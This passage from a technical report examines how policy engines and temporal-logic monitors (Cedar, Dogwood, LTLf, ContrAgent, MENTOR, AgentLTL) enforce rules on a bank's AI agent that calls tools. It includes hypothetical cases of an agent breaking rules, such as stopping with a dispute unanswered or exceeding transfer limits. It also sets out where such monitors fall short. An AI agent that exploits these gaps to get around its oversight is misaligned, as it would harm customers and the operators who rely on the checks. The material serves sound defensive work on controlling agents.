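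To enforce a hard limit, the bank should go back to passing the 24-hour total from its own ledger to an ordinary Cedar rule. AWS released rate limiting for its gateway as a separate feature at the same time as Dogwood, which suggests that AWS doesn't expect temporal policies to enforce hard limits on their own.

### Counters outside the formula

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, leaves the arithmetic out of the temporal logic. It keeps counters in the session state, such as the number of calls to each tool and the tokens the model has consumed. Before a call runs, the monitor works out what the counters would be with the call included, and compares them with fixed limits. Each comparison is true or false, so it can serve as an atom in an LTLf formula. The paper's example is a cap of two transfers per session:

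```
always (transfer_count ≤ 2)
```

The automaton for this formula needs two states, "no violation so far" and "violated", whatever the limit is. Raising the cap from 2 to 200 changes one constant, whereas the unrolled LTL formula would grow by 198 copies of `transfer`.

Arithmetic LTLf is LTLf with numerical comparisons as atoms. In its full form, a formula may compare values at different positions, for instance to require that each payment be smaller than the next. Paolo Felli and colleagues showed in 2023 that monitoring the full logic is undecidable in general, because a monitor has to work out whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the formula. ContrAgent avoids this by computing every atom from the current event and the session state. This leaves an ordinary LTLf formula, whose automaton is finite even though the counters can grow without limit.

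In ContrAgent, denied requests don't count toward a limit, because the monitor removes a call from the trace when a contract rejects it. A call that passes the check and then fails in the tool presumably still counts, since it is already in the trace when the result arrives.

ContrAgent's weak point is time, because its formal model has no clock. The software can test how long ago an event happened, which is enough to require a pause between two transfers, but R4 also depends on the third-latest transfer. The bank would have to write code that counts the transfers in the last five minutes. The formula would then be `always (recent_transfers ≤ 3)`, and the counter would contain nearly all of R4, as it did when the host passed a count to Cedar. R5 would likewise need a counter that adds up amounts and drops those older than a day.

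The temporal operators earn their place when a clause combines a total with an order of events. Suppose the bank decides that a manager has to approve before the agent's transfers in a session go beyond $4,000. With `total` as a counter of the session's transfers and `over` as shorthand for `transfer and total > 4000`, the clause has the same form as R2:

```
((not over) until manager_approved) or (always not over)
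```

After two transfers of $2,000 the total is exactly $4,000, and the agent may still read accounts and send mail. A third transfer, even of $10, makes `over` true, so the monitor rejects it unless a manager has approved. One approval removes the limit for the rest of the session, so the bank would still want R5 above it.

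## Duties that must be done before the session ends

R7 requires the agent to answer every opened dispute before the session ends. The other six clauses forbid certain calls, so each violation of them involves a call that the enforcement point could have refused. Suppose the agent opens dispute D5 for Ann, reads her account, emails her and stops. Each of these calls was allowed, but the agent broke R7 because it never called `answer_dispute`.

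### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide rules about traces into safety and liveness properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), define the two formally. For a property P, in words:

```
safety:    every trace that violates P has a finite beginning
           whose continuations all violate P
liveness:  every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies P
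```

R4 is a safety property. Once the agent has made four transfers in five minutes, nothing it does later can repair the violation. R2, R3, R5 and R6 are also safety properties, and Basin et al. (2012) classify history-based access rules in general the same way.

R7 is a liveness property as long as the session can continue, because the agent can still answer every open dispute, however many there are. Many policies mix safety and liveness. For example, the agent can permanently break a rule that joins R6 and R7 by sending a forbidden email, or leave it unfinished by not answering a dispute. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of single traces is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

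### What a monitor can do by refusing calls

The security automata in Schneider's paper can only stop a program, and he showed that monitors of this kind enforce nothing but safety properties. The core of the argument is short:

1. The monitor knows the trace so far, but not what the program will do next.
2. The program may stop at any moment, so the trace so far may turn out to be the whole trace.
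3. If the trace so far violates the policy, the monitor must already have prevented it, even if a later event could have repaired it.
4. A monitor can therefore enforce a policy exactly only if no violation can be repaired later, which makes the policy a safety property.

The trace violates R7 as soon as `open_dispute` returns, because the agent might stop there. A monitor that can only block calls could guarantee R7 only by blocking `open_dispute`, but then the agent could no longer open disputes for customers.

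Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can refuse every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, the bank could refuse every call except `answer_dispute` while a dispute is open, but the agent could still stop without answering.

### Refusing to end the session

The `end_session` call assumed in the first section gets around this problem. An agent's loop usually ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. The host program can instead keep the loop running until the agent calls `end_session` and the enforcement point allows the call.

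With a variable *d* for the dispute number, R7 in LTLf is:

```
always for every d: (opened(d) implies eventually answered(d))
```

`opened(d)` is true at the event where `open_dispute` returns the number *d*, and `answered(d)` is true at the event where `answer_dispute` returns a result for dispute *d*. LTLf suits R7 better than LTL because a condition under `eventually` has to become true by the last event of the session.

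The enforcement point needs a condition on the current request, which past operators provide:

```
pending(d) = (not answered(d)) since opened(d)

always (end_session implies not (for some d: pending(d)))
```

This version is a safety property because a violation now happens at one visible event. The monitor stores the set of pending disputes. In the following trace, the agent tries to end the session with dispute D6 unanswered.

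| | Event | Pending | R7 if the trace ended here | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | response `open_dispute`, D5 | D5 | violated | |
| 2 | response `open_dispute`, D6 | D5, D6 | violated | |
| 3 | response `answer_dispute`, D5 | D6 | violated | |
| 4 | request `end_session` | D6 | violated | deny |
| 5 | response `answer_dispute`, D6 | none | satisfied | |
| 6 | request `end_session` | none | satisfied | allow |

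The fourth column goes from "violated" to "satisfied" at event 5, which cannot happen with a safety property.

A Dogwood rule for `end_session` could look like this, assuming that `exists` accepts text as well as numbers:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"end_session", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (d: String).
        (!Action::"answer_dispute"::response{
             eventResource: resource, input.dispute: d }
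         since within 24h
         Action::"open_dispute"::response{
             eventResource: resource, output.dispute: d })
};
```

A policy that only compares the number of disputes opened with the number of answers would allow an agent to answer D5 twice and leave D6 unanswered.

The rule works only if the host program keeps running after the gateway denies `end_session`, because the gateway cannot stop it from quitting. InfoQ lists liveness rules on Dogwood's roadmap, but they had apparently not been released by the end of August 2026, since AWS still described temporal policies only as rules that allow or deny a request.

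### How MENTOR guides the agent

An agent whose request to stop is refused may not know what to do instead. Anand and colleagues show a run in which a different guard blocked fifty calls in a row. Their own system, MENTOR, tells the agent which call would help. It works in five steps:

1. Before the agent runs, MENTOR compiles the LTLf formulas into a graph. Each point in the graph stands for what the rest of the session still has to satisfy.
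2. The graph is a game between two players. At some points the agent chooses a call, and at others the environment (the tools and whatever lies behind them) chooses the result.
3. At each of the agent's points, MENTOR marks calls as unsafe or progressing. An unsafe call breaks a requirement at once or makes a later violation unavoidable. A progressing call brings an open duty closer to completion.
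4. During the run, MENTOR follows the actual calls and results through the graph. It refuses unsafe calls, and the refusal quotes the sentence of the manual that the call would break and suggests another call.
5. The call that ends the run, `done`, is unsafe while any duty is open.

When a call is safe but makes no progress on the open duties, MENTOR lets it through and adds a reminder of those duties to the result, so the agent can decide when to deal with them.

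The table shows how the markings change for the bank's earlier rule that the agent must read a customer's account before answering a dispute. It leaves out the rule's half-hour limit, which LTLf cannot express, and the identity check.

| Situation | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| D6 pending, account not read | `answer_dispute`, `end_session` | `read_account` |
| D6 pending, account read | `end_session` | `answer_dispute` |
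| Nothing pending | none | `end_session` |

In the first situation, a plain rule engine would refuse both `answer_dispute` and `end_session`, and the agent would have to work out for itself that it must call `read_account` first.

#### Calls that lead to a dead end

Looking ahead matters when clauses conflict, as R6 and R7 would if R6 also covered `answer_dispute`. No clause would forbid opening a dispute after a confidential document, but the agent could never answer the dispute and so never finish. A monitor that checks only the current call would allow `open_dispute`, but MENTOR's method can mark it as unsafe.

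The reverse order is harder to judge. If D6 is already pending and the agent wants to open a document, the call leads to a dead end only if the document is confidential, and the agent doesn't see the label until it opens the document. Anand and colleagues call a call safe if the run can still be completed compliantly afterward. MENTOR would therefore allow the call, since the document may turn out to be public. A stricter definition would require that the agent be able to complete the run no matter what the tools return. That would prevent this dead end but make R7 impossible to satisfy, because `answer_dispute` might fail every time.

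#### Duties that start with the customer

R7 has a loophole, because it still holds if Ann complains about a charge and the agent never opens a dispute. MENTOR can close gaps of this kind. Before the first tool call, a language model turns the task description into one or more structured events, and such an event can start a duty. In the travel example, a request for a trip from Toronto to Chicago creates a duty to book it, which stays open until a booking succeeds. The bank could likewise start the duty at Ann's complaint, but it would then depend on a model to recognize complaints.

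If a company runs the model itself, MENTOR can also change the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). It sets them to zero for tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names and raises them for tokens that continue a progressing call. The increase grows with every step in which the agent does something else.

Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR does not suit agents that must interact with people, because it checks only tool calls. When the bank's assistant asks Ann a question, its turn ends without a tool call but the session continues, so the host program has to distinguish a pause for her reply from an attempt to end the session.

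### Checking after the run

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a system that blocks any tool call that would definitely violate a rule. A rule with `eventually` can still be satisfied until the run ends, so the system checks such rules on the finished trace.

For R7, a check after the run reports that dispute D6 has no answer. The agent has broken the clause, but an employee can still answer the dispute the same afternoon. The check also works when a customer closes the window or the connection drops, as long as the trace survives.

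Enforcing the other clauses can cause a violation of R7. One AgentLTL setting terminates the run after three violations of the same rule. If the agent requested a $2,600 transfer three times while D6 was pending, termination would leave the dispute unanswered. Elkoussy and Perez warn more generally that stopping a procedure halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. It is safer for the bank to refuse the transfer and let the agent continue.

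### Acting in the agent's place

An enforcement point can also perform duties itself. XACML, an XML-based authorization standard from the OASIS consortium, lets a policy attach obligations to a decision. An obligation is an operation that the enforcement point must perform along with the decision. Under version 3.0, an enforcement point that denies by default may let a request through only if it understands the obligations and can carry them out.

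The bank's policy could permit `open_dispute` with an obligation to put the new dispute on an employee's task list. The enforcement point can do this immediately, so the bank no longer depends on the agent to remember. But XACML standardizes only the form of an obligation, so its effect depends on the enforcement point's code. The policy also does not track whether anybody answers the dispute. A Rego policy can return a similar instruction along with `allow`, because a Rego decision can be any document.

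#### Holding calls back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, monitors that can both insert and suppress actions. In one of their examples, a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions and lets the program continue as if they had succeeded. When the program performs the audit, the monitor carries out the actions it held back. If the program never performs the audit, those actions are never carried out, so the rule holds.

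Edit automata can therefore enforce some liveness properties, though not all. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a system in which a program must eventually close every resource it opens. Applied to disputes, a session without end could go like this:

```
open D1, open D2, answer D1, open D3, answer D2, open D4, answer D3, ...
```

The agent answers every dispute, but at least one is always pending, so the monitor can never release the calls. In theory, this problem disappears if every session ends.

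In practice, the monitor cannot hold back a call and report success if the agent needs the real result. `open_dispute` returns a number that the bank's system assigns, and an e-mail that is held back gets no reply. The monitor could instead insert the missing `answer_dispute` call, but it would have to write the answer. A standard sentence such as "We have received your dispute" would satisfy the formula without helping Ann.

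#### Causing events

*Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) sorts events by what an enforcer can do about them. In its example of a building with automatic doors, the enforcer can suppress a door's opening and cause a door to close, but can only observe knocks. A rule that nobody may ever knock is a safety property, yet no enforcer can guarantee it.

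In the bank's case, the enforcer can only observe a dropped connection, but it can respond to one by causing an event. Let `handed_over(d)` mean that dispute *d* has gone to an employee's task list:

```
always for every d:
    ((session_ended and pending(d)) implies handed_over(d))
```

If the connection drops while D6 is pending, the enforcer causes `handed_over(D6)` at the same moment. This rule is weaker than R7 because the agent still hasn't answered the dispute, but the enforcer can satisfy it without the agent's help.

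Hublet and colleagues require that a policy's truth at any moment depend only on present and past events, and their enforcer repairs each violation as it arises. They prove that every property enforceable in this sense is a safety property. Being able to cause events is therefore not enough for an enforcer to handle `eventually`, and the bank must first set a deadline.

### Deadlines

A deadline names such a moment. Suppose the bank replaces R7 with "answer every dispute within 24 hours":

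```
always for every d:
    (opened(d) implies eventually within 24h answered(d))
```

A duty to answer within 24 hours is a safety property, because once 24 hours pass without an answer, the violation is visible and nothing can undo it. A monitor that can only refuse calls still cannot enforce the deadline because it cannot stop time from passing, as Schneider points out in a similar case.

He adds that a limit measured in execution steps is different. The bank could require an answer within the agent's next ten tool calls. After nine other calls, the enforcement point refuses everything except `answer_dispute`. The agent then cannot exceed the limit, although it may stop and leave the dispute unanswered.

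For a deadline in hours, the enforcement point has to act before time runs out. In the style of Hublet and colleagues, the rule could hand over any dispute that has been pending for 23 hours:

```
always for every d:
    (((not answered(d)) since at least 23h ago opened(d))
        implies once handed_over(d))
```

The operator `since at least 23h ago` requires the opening to be at least 23 hours old. The monitor evaluates the formula only when an event arrives, so if the agent makes no calls overnight, the host program has to add a regular clock event for the check to happen on time.

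A session may last ten minutes, but the deadline continues after it. A temporal policy on AWS's gateway would stop tracking D6 when the session ended, so, as with R5, it is better to check this rule against the bank's own records. An hourly program can search the dispute database for old, unanswered cases without temporal logic.

### When the agent cannot do its duty

If the system behind `answer_dispute` is down, the agent's call returns an error, so D6 remains pending and the enforcement point refuses `end_session`. The agent tries again, and this loop can continue until the system recovers or the budget runs out.

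In MENTOR a failed call does not fulfil a duty either. If the manual allows an exception, the formula has to include it. The bank could accept a handover to an employee:

```
always for every d:
    (opened(d) implies eventually (answered(d) or handed_over(d)))
```

`pending(d)` has to change in the same way, so that a handover also ends it. The agent could then hand over every dispute without trying to answer any. To prevent this, the bank can permit the handover tool only after a failed attempt to answer the same dispute.

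In Dogwood, denied calls and failed calls both produce error events. If the handover rule matches `answer_dispute::error`, an agent that was denied because it hadn't read the customer's account could therefore hand over the dispute. The bank can avoid this by having `answer_dispute` return a normal response during an outage, with a field such as `output.status: "unavailable"` for the handover rule to check, because a denied call never produces a response. The rule for `end_session` must then check the same field, or it would count an "unavailable" response as an answer.

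If the handover tool is down as well, only a limit on the number of refusals can end the loop. In one benchmark, Anand and colleagues let an agent make 40 tool calls and had MENTOR stop refusing `done` after 25, whether or not duties were still open. A bank that sets such a limit should have the host program alert an employee when the limit is reached and record the pending disputes somewhere other than the failed systems.

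## What can be proved about the finished policy, and what checking costs

Before the bank deploys or changes a policy, it needs to know whether the new version allows anything the old one denied, whether each `permit` can ever apply, and whether a `forbid` completely cancels a `permit`. Tests cannot settle these questions, because the answers must hold for every possible request and tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of.

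### How Cedar answers

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit for such questions. The toolkit translates a set of Cedar rules into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the rules allow, then passes the formula to a solver, as Agent-C does. In the table, O(*x*) means that the old rules allow request *x*, and N(*x*) means that the new rules do.

| Question | The solver searches for a request *x* with | If there is none |
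|---|---|---|
| Does the change allow anything new? | N(*x*) and not O(*x*) | It grants no new access |
| Does the change remove anything? | O(*x*) and not N(*x*) | It breaks no existing access |
| Can a certain `permit` ever apply? | All its conditions true | The conditions contradict each other |
| Does the `permit` have any effect beside the `forbid` rules? | The `permit` true and every `forbid` false | The `forbid` rules cancel it |

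Together, the answers to the first two questions place a change in one of four classes: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable.

AWS gives examples of faulty agent rules that are easy to overlook. One permits refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and "Platinum" at once, where the author meant "or". Another permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but a separate `forbid` blocks all refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the `permit` never takes effect. Trying to attach such rules to AWS's gateway fails and returns a description of the problem.

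AWS's worked comparison concerns a photo-sharing application. A single rule lets users view or comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. A developer splits this into three simpler rules. Owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and a `forbid` blocks private files. In short form:

```
old:  owner or (image and not private)
new:  (owner or image) and not private
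```

1. The solver looks for a request that the old rule allows and the new rules deny. It finds one when Ann asks for her own private photo. The old rule allows this because she is the owner, and the new `forbid` blocks it.
2. The solver then looks for a request that only the new rules allow. There isn't one. If the new rules allow a request, the photo is not private and is either Ann's own or an image file, and the old rule allows both.
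3. The toolkit therefore reports the new version as "less permissive", for viewing and for commenting.

After the developer moves the exception for private files into the rule about image files, the toolkit reports the two versions as equivalent.

An edit can also make a policy more permissive when its author expects it to become stricter. In another AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. In the new version, the `unless` clause also requires the order to exceed 200 units. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition units, which the old rule refused, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

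#### Sound, complete and decidable

AWS calls the analysis sound and complete. Soundness means that if the toolkit reports that two versions are equivalent, they agree on every request. Completeness means that if it reports a difference, they differ on at least one real request. The team wrote the translation in Lean and proved both properties there.

The translation also has to produce formulas for which the solver always reaches an answer, a property called decidability. A solver can search forever on statements about "every entity", so Cutler and colleagues avoided them. For example, the formulas have to rule out a team being a member of itself through a chain of other teams. The translation states this only for the finite list of entities that matter to the rules being analyzed. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorization language had a translation with all three properties.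 On the rules of their example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average, so a developer could run the analysis after every edit.

The proofs cover only requests that match the schema. For example, the two versions of R1 in the section on Cedar and Rego differ only if the amount is missing or has the wrong type. If the schema requires a whole-number amount, Cedar Analysis should report them as equivalent, although only the second version is safe when the enforcement point omits the field.

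### A permit that no session can satisfy

Some faults depend on the order of calls. AWS's gateway documentation includes a Dogwood rule that permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. If the bank adopts this rule but forgets to permit the lookup, the engine refuses every lookup, as with the dispute rule in the section on temporal logics. No lookup can then return an account, so no transfer can go through.

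Cedar Analysis would not find this fault, because Dogwood turns the temporal condition into a true-or-false field in the Cedar context. A solver that isn't given how the field gets its value can set it to true, and then the `permit` applies.

An analysis that covered sessions would need to know how traces come about. In LTL, the relevant facts and the question look like this, with `lookup_request` for a request that the engine has allowed:

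```
always (lookup_response implies once lookup_request)
always not lookup_request
eventually (transfer and once lookup_response)
```

The first line holds for any enforcement point that sees every call, and the second follows from the missing `permit`. Together they rule out `lookup_response`, which the third line requires, so no trace satisfies all three. The solver would report that the transfer rule can never apply.

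A simpler program can find many such faults without a solver:

1. Make a list of the tools that some `permit` allows without any temporal condition.
2. Add a tool if one of its `permit` rules needs responses only from tools already on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.

The engine can never allow a tool that is missing from the final list. The method also detects circular rules, such as an identity check that requires an account read and an account read that requires the identity check. It ignores time windows, field values and every `forbid`, so a tool on the list may still be unusable.

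### How hard the question becomes

To check whether a temporal rule can ever apply, a program has to decide whether any trace satisfies its formula, which is the satisfiability problem. Comparing two versions of the rule is the same problem, because the program looks for a trace that satisfies the new formula but not the old one.

A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Past operators don't change this. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi proved the same result for LTLf in 2013. Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger showed in the early 1990s that adding time windows over whole-number timestamps makes the problem harder, so that a program needs exponential memory in the worst case.

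When temporal formulas can have variables over data, no program can decide for every formula whether some session satisfies it. A session's history is a finite table of facts, such as which customer confirmed which payee, and a formula can query that table with `once`. One can therefore translate any first-order statement about a table of pairs into a temporal formula that some session satisfies exactly if the statement is true of some finite table. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every such statement, whether such a table exists.

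The theorem applies to Rego too, because a rule that combines lists with `some`, `not` and `every` can express any of these statements.

| Language | Can a program always decide whether a rule can apply? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 75.1 ms on average in the tests by Cutler and colleagues |
| LTL and LTLf | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Metric temporal logic with whole-number timestamps | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete |
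| First-order temporal logic and MFOTL | No | Undecidable |
| Rego | No | Undecidable |

Because the question is undecidable, any solver that never gives a wrong answer will fail to finish on some rules, though it can still answer for many others. Dogwood's core is a subset of MFOTL, and a subset can be easier to check than the full logic, but Dogwood has the features the argument uses, namely named values, negation and fields that must match across events.

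Hublet and colleagues also proved that no program can decide, for every MFOTL policy about the past and present, whether an enforcer can guarantee it. The theorem applies whenever the enforcer can suppress some event with at least two fields and there is another event it can only observe. The bank meets both conditions because the engine can block `transfer`, which has payee and amount fields, but can only observe a dropped connection.

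The researchers also found a way around the problem. Every policy that an enforcer can guarantee has an equivalent version in a restricted form. In this form, each way of violating the policy must include an event that the enforcer can suppress, or the absence of an event that it can cause. R2 fits easily:

```
always not (for some c: read_account(c) and not once verified(c))
```

The engine can prevent any violation by blocking `read_account(c)`. Dogwood rules have this form automatically because each one decides on a request that the engine can refuse. An author working in plain MFOTL may have to rewrite a policy into this form by hand.

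### Two positions from one company

AWS explains its choice of Cedar for its agent gateway by arguing that central enforcement can work at scale only if a policy is easier for people to reason about than the agent it controls. It calls Cedar "fast, straightforward to read, and analyzable through automated reasoning". On this view, a policy that nobody can check in advance would be another unpredictable system.

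Dogwood is based on the view that a policy language must be able to express the rules companies actually have. In the release announcement, AWS calls for "boundaries on sequences of actions, not only individual ones", but concedes that its older checks judge each request "quickly and provably". Another announcement, listed on AWS's open-source blog, describes Dogwood in its title as "runtime verification for AI agents", which means checking the run that is actually taking place instead of proving something about all possible runs.

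Jean-Baptiste Tristan co-wrote both the case for Cedar and, according to InfoQ, the release of Dogwood, so the two positions do not come from rival teams. AWS kept the languages separate, which preserved Cedar's analysis for companies that need only stateless rules. Because every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, a company can add temporal conditions later without rewriting its existing policies.

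The loss is smaller than it appears, because keeping R4 in Cedar wouldn't give the bank a proof about sessions either. The bank's own program would supply the count, and Cedar Analysis can't check that count.

### What the bank can still prove

#### Removing the temporal conditions

Cedar Analysis remains useful for a Dogwood policy if the bank first makes a simplified copy, removing the `when temporal` block from each `permit` and deleting every `forbid` that has one. The copy is plain Cedar, and it allows every request that the full policy could allow in any session.

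If the toolkit proves that the copy never allows a transfer above $2,500, the full policy never allows one either, however the agent behaves. The bank can check R1 this way after every edit.

The reverse does not hold. In the example with the missing lookup rule, the copy allows the transfers, whereas the real policy refuses them all. A reported "yes" may therefore be a false alarm, so the analysis remains sound but is no longer complete. The method also can't compare temporal conditions with each other. If the bank shortens R3's lapse from an hour to 30 minutes, the copies of both versions are identical.

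#### A fixed set of customers

The bank can also replace the variables in a formula with a few fixed values, which turns it into LTL, possibly with time windows. Satisfiability is then decidable, but the answer covers only those values. For one common kind of rule, a single customer is enough. Suppose the old and new versions of a rule both have this form, where the condition concerns only customer *c*:

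```
always for every c: (request(c) implies condition(c))
```

1. Suppose the new version allows some trace that the old one forbids. Then some customer, say Ann, has a request that violates the old version.
2. Replace every event about other customers with a blank event at the same time.
3. The new version still allows the trace, because Ann's events have not changed and the blank events contain no requests.
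4. The old version still forbids it, because Ann's request still fails its condition.

So if the versions differ at all, they differ on a trace in which Ann is the only customer. This argument fails for the faulty version of R2 that unlocks an account after anybody's identity check, because its condition refers to a second customer. It also fails for R5 if the limit covers the whole session, because payments by several customers add up.

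#### Traces of limited length

A program can instead consider only traces of at most *k* events and give each position its own variables for the tool, the customer, the amount and the time. At the fourth position, `once p` then becomes "p at position 1, 2, 3 or 4". The resulting formula no longer refers to an unlimited number of events or customers, so a solver can handle it, including its counts and sums.

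If a developer mistakenly changes R4's comparison from `n > 3` to `n > 4`, the shortest trace that reveals the error has four transfer requests within five minutes. Checking traces of up to four requests finds the error, but stopping at three misses it. Exceeding R5's $5,000 limit takes at least three transfers if R1 is in force, because two payments of $2,500 only reach the limit.

A check of this kind proves nothing about longer traces. Daniel Jackson, the designer of the modelling language Alloy, relies on what he calls the small scope hypothesis, that most errors show up in some small example. This seems reasonable for the bank's rules, whose limits are small, but it would be a poor assumption for a cap of 500 calls.

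#### Recorded calls

Before a team accepts a change to its rules, AWS's Greenlight service can show which recorded calls the change would have blocked, Help Net Security reports. Replaying recorded calls works for any rule that a program can evaluate, but it covers only calls that agents have already made.

Greenlight also uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules. According to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), it looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. Neither account explains whether this analysis covers Dogwood's temporal conditions. Such combinations can often be found without analyzing temporal conditions, for instance by checking whether an agent may both open confidential documents and send outside mail.

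### The cost of each decision

A stateless decision is fast. AWS writes that application developers typically report that a Cedar decision takes less than a millisecond. A temporal engine must also update its record of the past, and the overhead depends on how it stores that record.

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, describe a monitor for MFOTL that keeps small tables instead of the whole trace. For a condition such as "not withdrawn since confirmed, within an hour", the table has one row for each confirmed payment and its age. When a new event arrives, the monitor does four things:

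1. It deletes the row of any payment that the customer has now withdrawn.
2. It adds the time since the last event to every age.
3. It deletes rows that are more than an hour old.
4. It adds a row with age zero for any payment the customer has just confirmed.

The condition holds for every payment that has a row. With timestamps in whole seconds, a payment can have at most about 3,600 different ages, however long the session lasts. Basin and colleagues proved that the memory for a whole formula grows only polynomially with the amount of data in the log, provided that the clock advances after at most a fixed number of events. They contrast this with an earlier method that handles a logic at least as expressive as MFOTL but needs an amount of memory that no fixed number of nested exponentials can bound.

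Hublet and colleagues tested a newer program of this kind, EnfPoly, on a 2.4 GHz laptop processor. They used random formulas and random traces of 1,000 steps, with three kinds of events, each with one field. EnfPoly took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event on average, and less than 0.01 in most settings. Deciding which events to block or cause took up to 50% more time than only reporting violations. EnfPoly's memory use stayed constant, while that of GREP, an enforcer that doesn't support variables, grew steadily over the trace.

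These figures suggest that temporal logic need not make an agent noticeably slower. But the tests drew the field values from a fixed range, so the number of customers could not grow as it would at a bank. They also left out storing events on disk and reaching that storage over a network, which probably take longer than evaluating the formula.

#### When the engine searches the log

An engine that searches the recorded events at each decision, instead of keeping tables, is simpler to build. In a session with 1,000 events, its last decision reads up to 1,000 records. If it decides at every event, it reads about 500,000 records in all, while a monitor that keeps tables makes 1,000 updates. Dogwood's evaluation time can depend on the length of the log for the same reason, and AWS's 24-hour limit on windows also caps how much the service has to search.

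Some rules force an engine to search the log after a request arrives. Suppose a rule refers to the spending limit a customer had at the time of an earlier event, and the bank's records can return the limit for a given customer but cannot list all customers. A monitor can't build a table in advance because the relevant customer isn't known until the request arrives.

*Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem in privacy law. Earlier monitors rejected any formula that contained such a part, although several requirements in HIPAA and in the GLBA, a US law on financial privacy, contain one. The paper presents a program that examines a formula before the monitor starts. For each predicate, the policy writer declares which fields the monitor must already know and which it can then look up. The program uses these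 declarations to determine which parts of the formula can have tables. For the other parts, the monitor searches the log.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared this mixture with searching the log for everything. On artificial logs, the mixture was 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast for rules from HIPAA, but at most 1.5 times as fast for rules from the GLBA. The gain depends on how often the monitor uses the tables, because building a table takes time even if no later event needs it.

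### Whether people read and write the formulas correctly

A solver can compare two formulas, but someone still has to judge whether either one matches the written clause. Experiments with people suggest that LTL makes this difficult.

In 2019 Christoph Czepa, Uwe Zdun and colleagues published a controlled experiment with 215 participants on writing compliance rules in three notations: LTL, the Event Processing Language and property specification patterns. The Event Processing Language resembles database queries over a stream of events. The patterns are fixed phrases such as "A precedes B" or "B is absent after A", which are the forms of R2 and R6. Participants wrote the most correct rules with the patterns, though more advanced participants did about equally well with the Event Processing Language.

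Czepa and Zdun also tested how well people understand finished rules, in two experiments with 216 participants in total. Each participant worked with one of the three notations, assigned at random. The patterns were the easiest to understand, followed by the Event Processing Language and then LTL, and the differences were statistically significant in both experiments.

In a 2023 study, Ben Greenman and colleagues examined the mistakes people make with LTL. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and one round of think-aloud interviews with researchers and LTL learners. Participants explained formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and decided whether given traces satisfied formulas. They made the most errors when writing formulas from English, which is the task a policy author has.

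One mistake they found was to leave out `always`, as if a formula automatically applied at every position. For R6, that gives:

```
opened implies always not mail
```

LTL evaluates this formula at the first event only. If the agent reads an account, then opens a confidential document and then sends outside mail, `opened` is false at the first event, so the formula is true and the monitor reports nothing. Another mistake was to treat `p until q` as true even if q never happens. A reader who makes it would not see why the LTL formula for R2 needs its second half.

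Dogwood prevents the `always` mistake because the engine evaluates each rule at every request it covers. Its common operators, such as `formerly` and `count_within`, also resemble the patterns that did best in the experiments. But none of these studies tested Dogwood, and LTL has no counterpart to its nested counts and sums.

In AWS's services, a language model often drafts the rule and a person reviews it, so the person reads the rule but doesn't do the error-prone work of writing it. But the reviewers at a bank may be compliance staff with no training in logic, whereas Greenman's participants had at least begun to learn LTL. Such staff would probably find a short trace that the new rule allows and the old one refuses easier to judge than either formula.

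## Evidence from policy documents and agent trials

A language that can refer to earlier calls is worth using only if companies have enough clauses that need it and agents break those clauses when nothing stops them. Nobody seems to have published a count of such clauses in companies' own policies, but researchers have published a few policies with their formal rules, and several teams have tested agents with and without enforcement.

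### How many clauses need history

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated into Cedar a policy for an agent that works with patients' records. Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 draft the policy and then expanded it with a hazard analysis, because the benchmark they used, MedAgentBench, has no safety policy.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the benchmark and listed 29 Cedar rules that refused calls. Fifteen come from the policy text, and the other fourteen copy checks from the code of Hong's tool server. The researchers label rules that read facts about the session but don't publish a total. The table is a tally based on those labels and the rules' names.

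| Source of the rule | Rules | Rules that need history | Refusals from rules that need history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | 15 | 8 | 1,667 of 1,841 |
| Tool server's code | 14 | 1 | 175 of 917 |
| Both | 29 | 9 | 1,842 of 2,758 |

The eight rules from the policy text include a limit of one patient per session and a ban on repeating a failed write. The tool server's checks mostly concern the format of a single request, such as the coding system for a drug. This is expected because a tool's code usually handles one call at a time.

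Most of the policy has no corresponding Cedar rule. The paper counts 88 rules in the policy, while a comment in the published Cedar files counts 56 points and lists rules for 16 of them. Four of the eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern text, such as how the agent presents itself or explains its clinical reasoning. At least nine of the 56 points, about one in six, require history.

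The host program supplies the facts for rules that need history. The one-patient rule, for example, only tests whether `current_call_patient_mismatch` is true, and the code that compares patients is outside the policy. Mondl and colleagues list temporal logic as future work.

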